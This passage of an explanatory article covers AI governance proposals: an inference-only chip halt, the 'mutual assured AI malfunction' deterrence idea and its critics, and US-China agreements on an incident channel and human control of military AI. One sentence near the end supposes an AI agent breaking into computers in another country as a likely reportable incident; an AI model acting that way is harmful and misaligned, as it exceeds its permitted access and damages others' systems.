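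Another proposal would change the chips themselves. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers suggested a halt of perhaps ten years in making chips that can train new frontier models. Factories would make chips for inference only. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, two of the researchers, explain in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that such chips would restrict operations that training needs. An inspector could then learn something about a site's use from the model of chip, which is impossible with today's general-purpose accelerators. The halt would also cut off the supply of new chips for training advertising and weather models. Reinforcement learning spends much of its time on inference, so the new chips could still do part of the work for a secret training run on old ones.

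### Deterrence without an agreement

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that rival states could restrain each other without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. They say that a state close to building an AI that would let it dominate its rivals should expect those rivals to sabotage the project. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The rivals would begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, and could go as far as firing missiles at data centres.

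The threat works only if governments can see which project is about to succeed. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in 2025 that they probably can't. Chip counts and electricity use are poor measures of progress, an important advance may come from a better algorithm, and a breakthrough could happen faster than spies can report it. A government might then attack too late, or attack a harmless project. Intensive spying could also look like the first stage of sabotage.

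Hendrycks and his co-authors expect spies to find out what satellites cannot show. The leading projects have large staffs and depend on company networks that are not secure against a determined state. Burying a data centre to hide or protect it would be slow and expensive. In a reply to critics later in 2025, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argued that deterrence does not need perfect information. Nuclear rivals lived with considerable uncertainty about each other.

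The claim about the size of the projects is well supported, since a campus like Abilene is easy to find. But a state considering sabotage must also judge what the machines are computing and how close the project is to success. Nuclear deterrence never required that kind of information, because each side knew the other already had the weapons. An agreement with inspections could supply some of the missing information about AI projects, and would also make a mistaken attack less likely.

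### What the United States and China have agreed

In September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their nearly identical statements, which differ mainly in that the American one calls AI "super intelligence". InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the governments did not specify which incidents would count, what each side would have to share, or when the channel would open.

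Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent then announced they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. China's foreign ministry mentioned preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control, but not limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. President Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

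TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the new understanding. The proposals for counting chips or rerunning training would not help much, because they cannot show whether an officer approved a strike. Trump also said on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their contents or when negotiations would start.

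The incident channel is the most practical of these steps. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on which ones to pass on. An AI agent that broke into computers in the other country would be a likely case. The channel could reduce the risk of misunderstanding after an accident, but it would not reveal a training run that went according to plan.

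In the United States, the new checks are voluntary. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia promised the White House they would hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to the White House statement quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a Russian state media report. Depending on their access, the auditors might see code and training records that satellites cannot photograph. The announced terms do not give foreign governments access to the auditors' findings.
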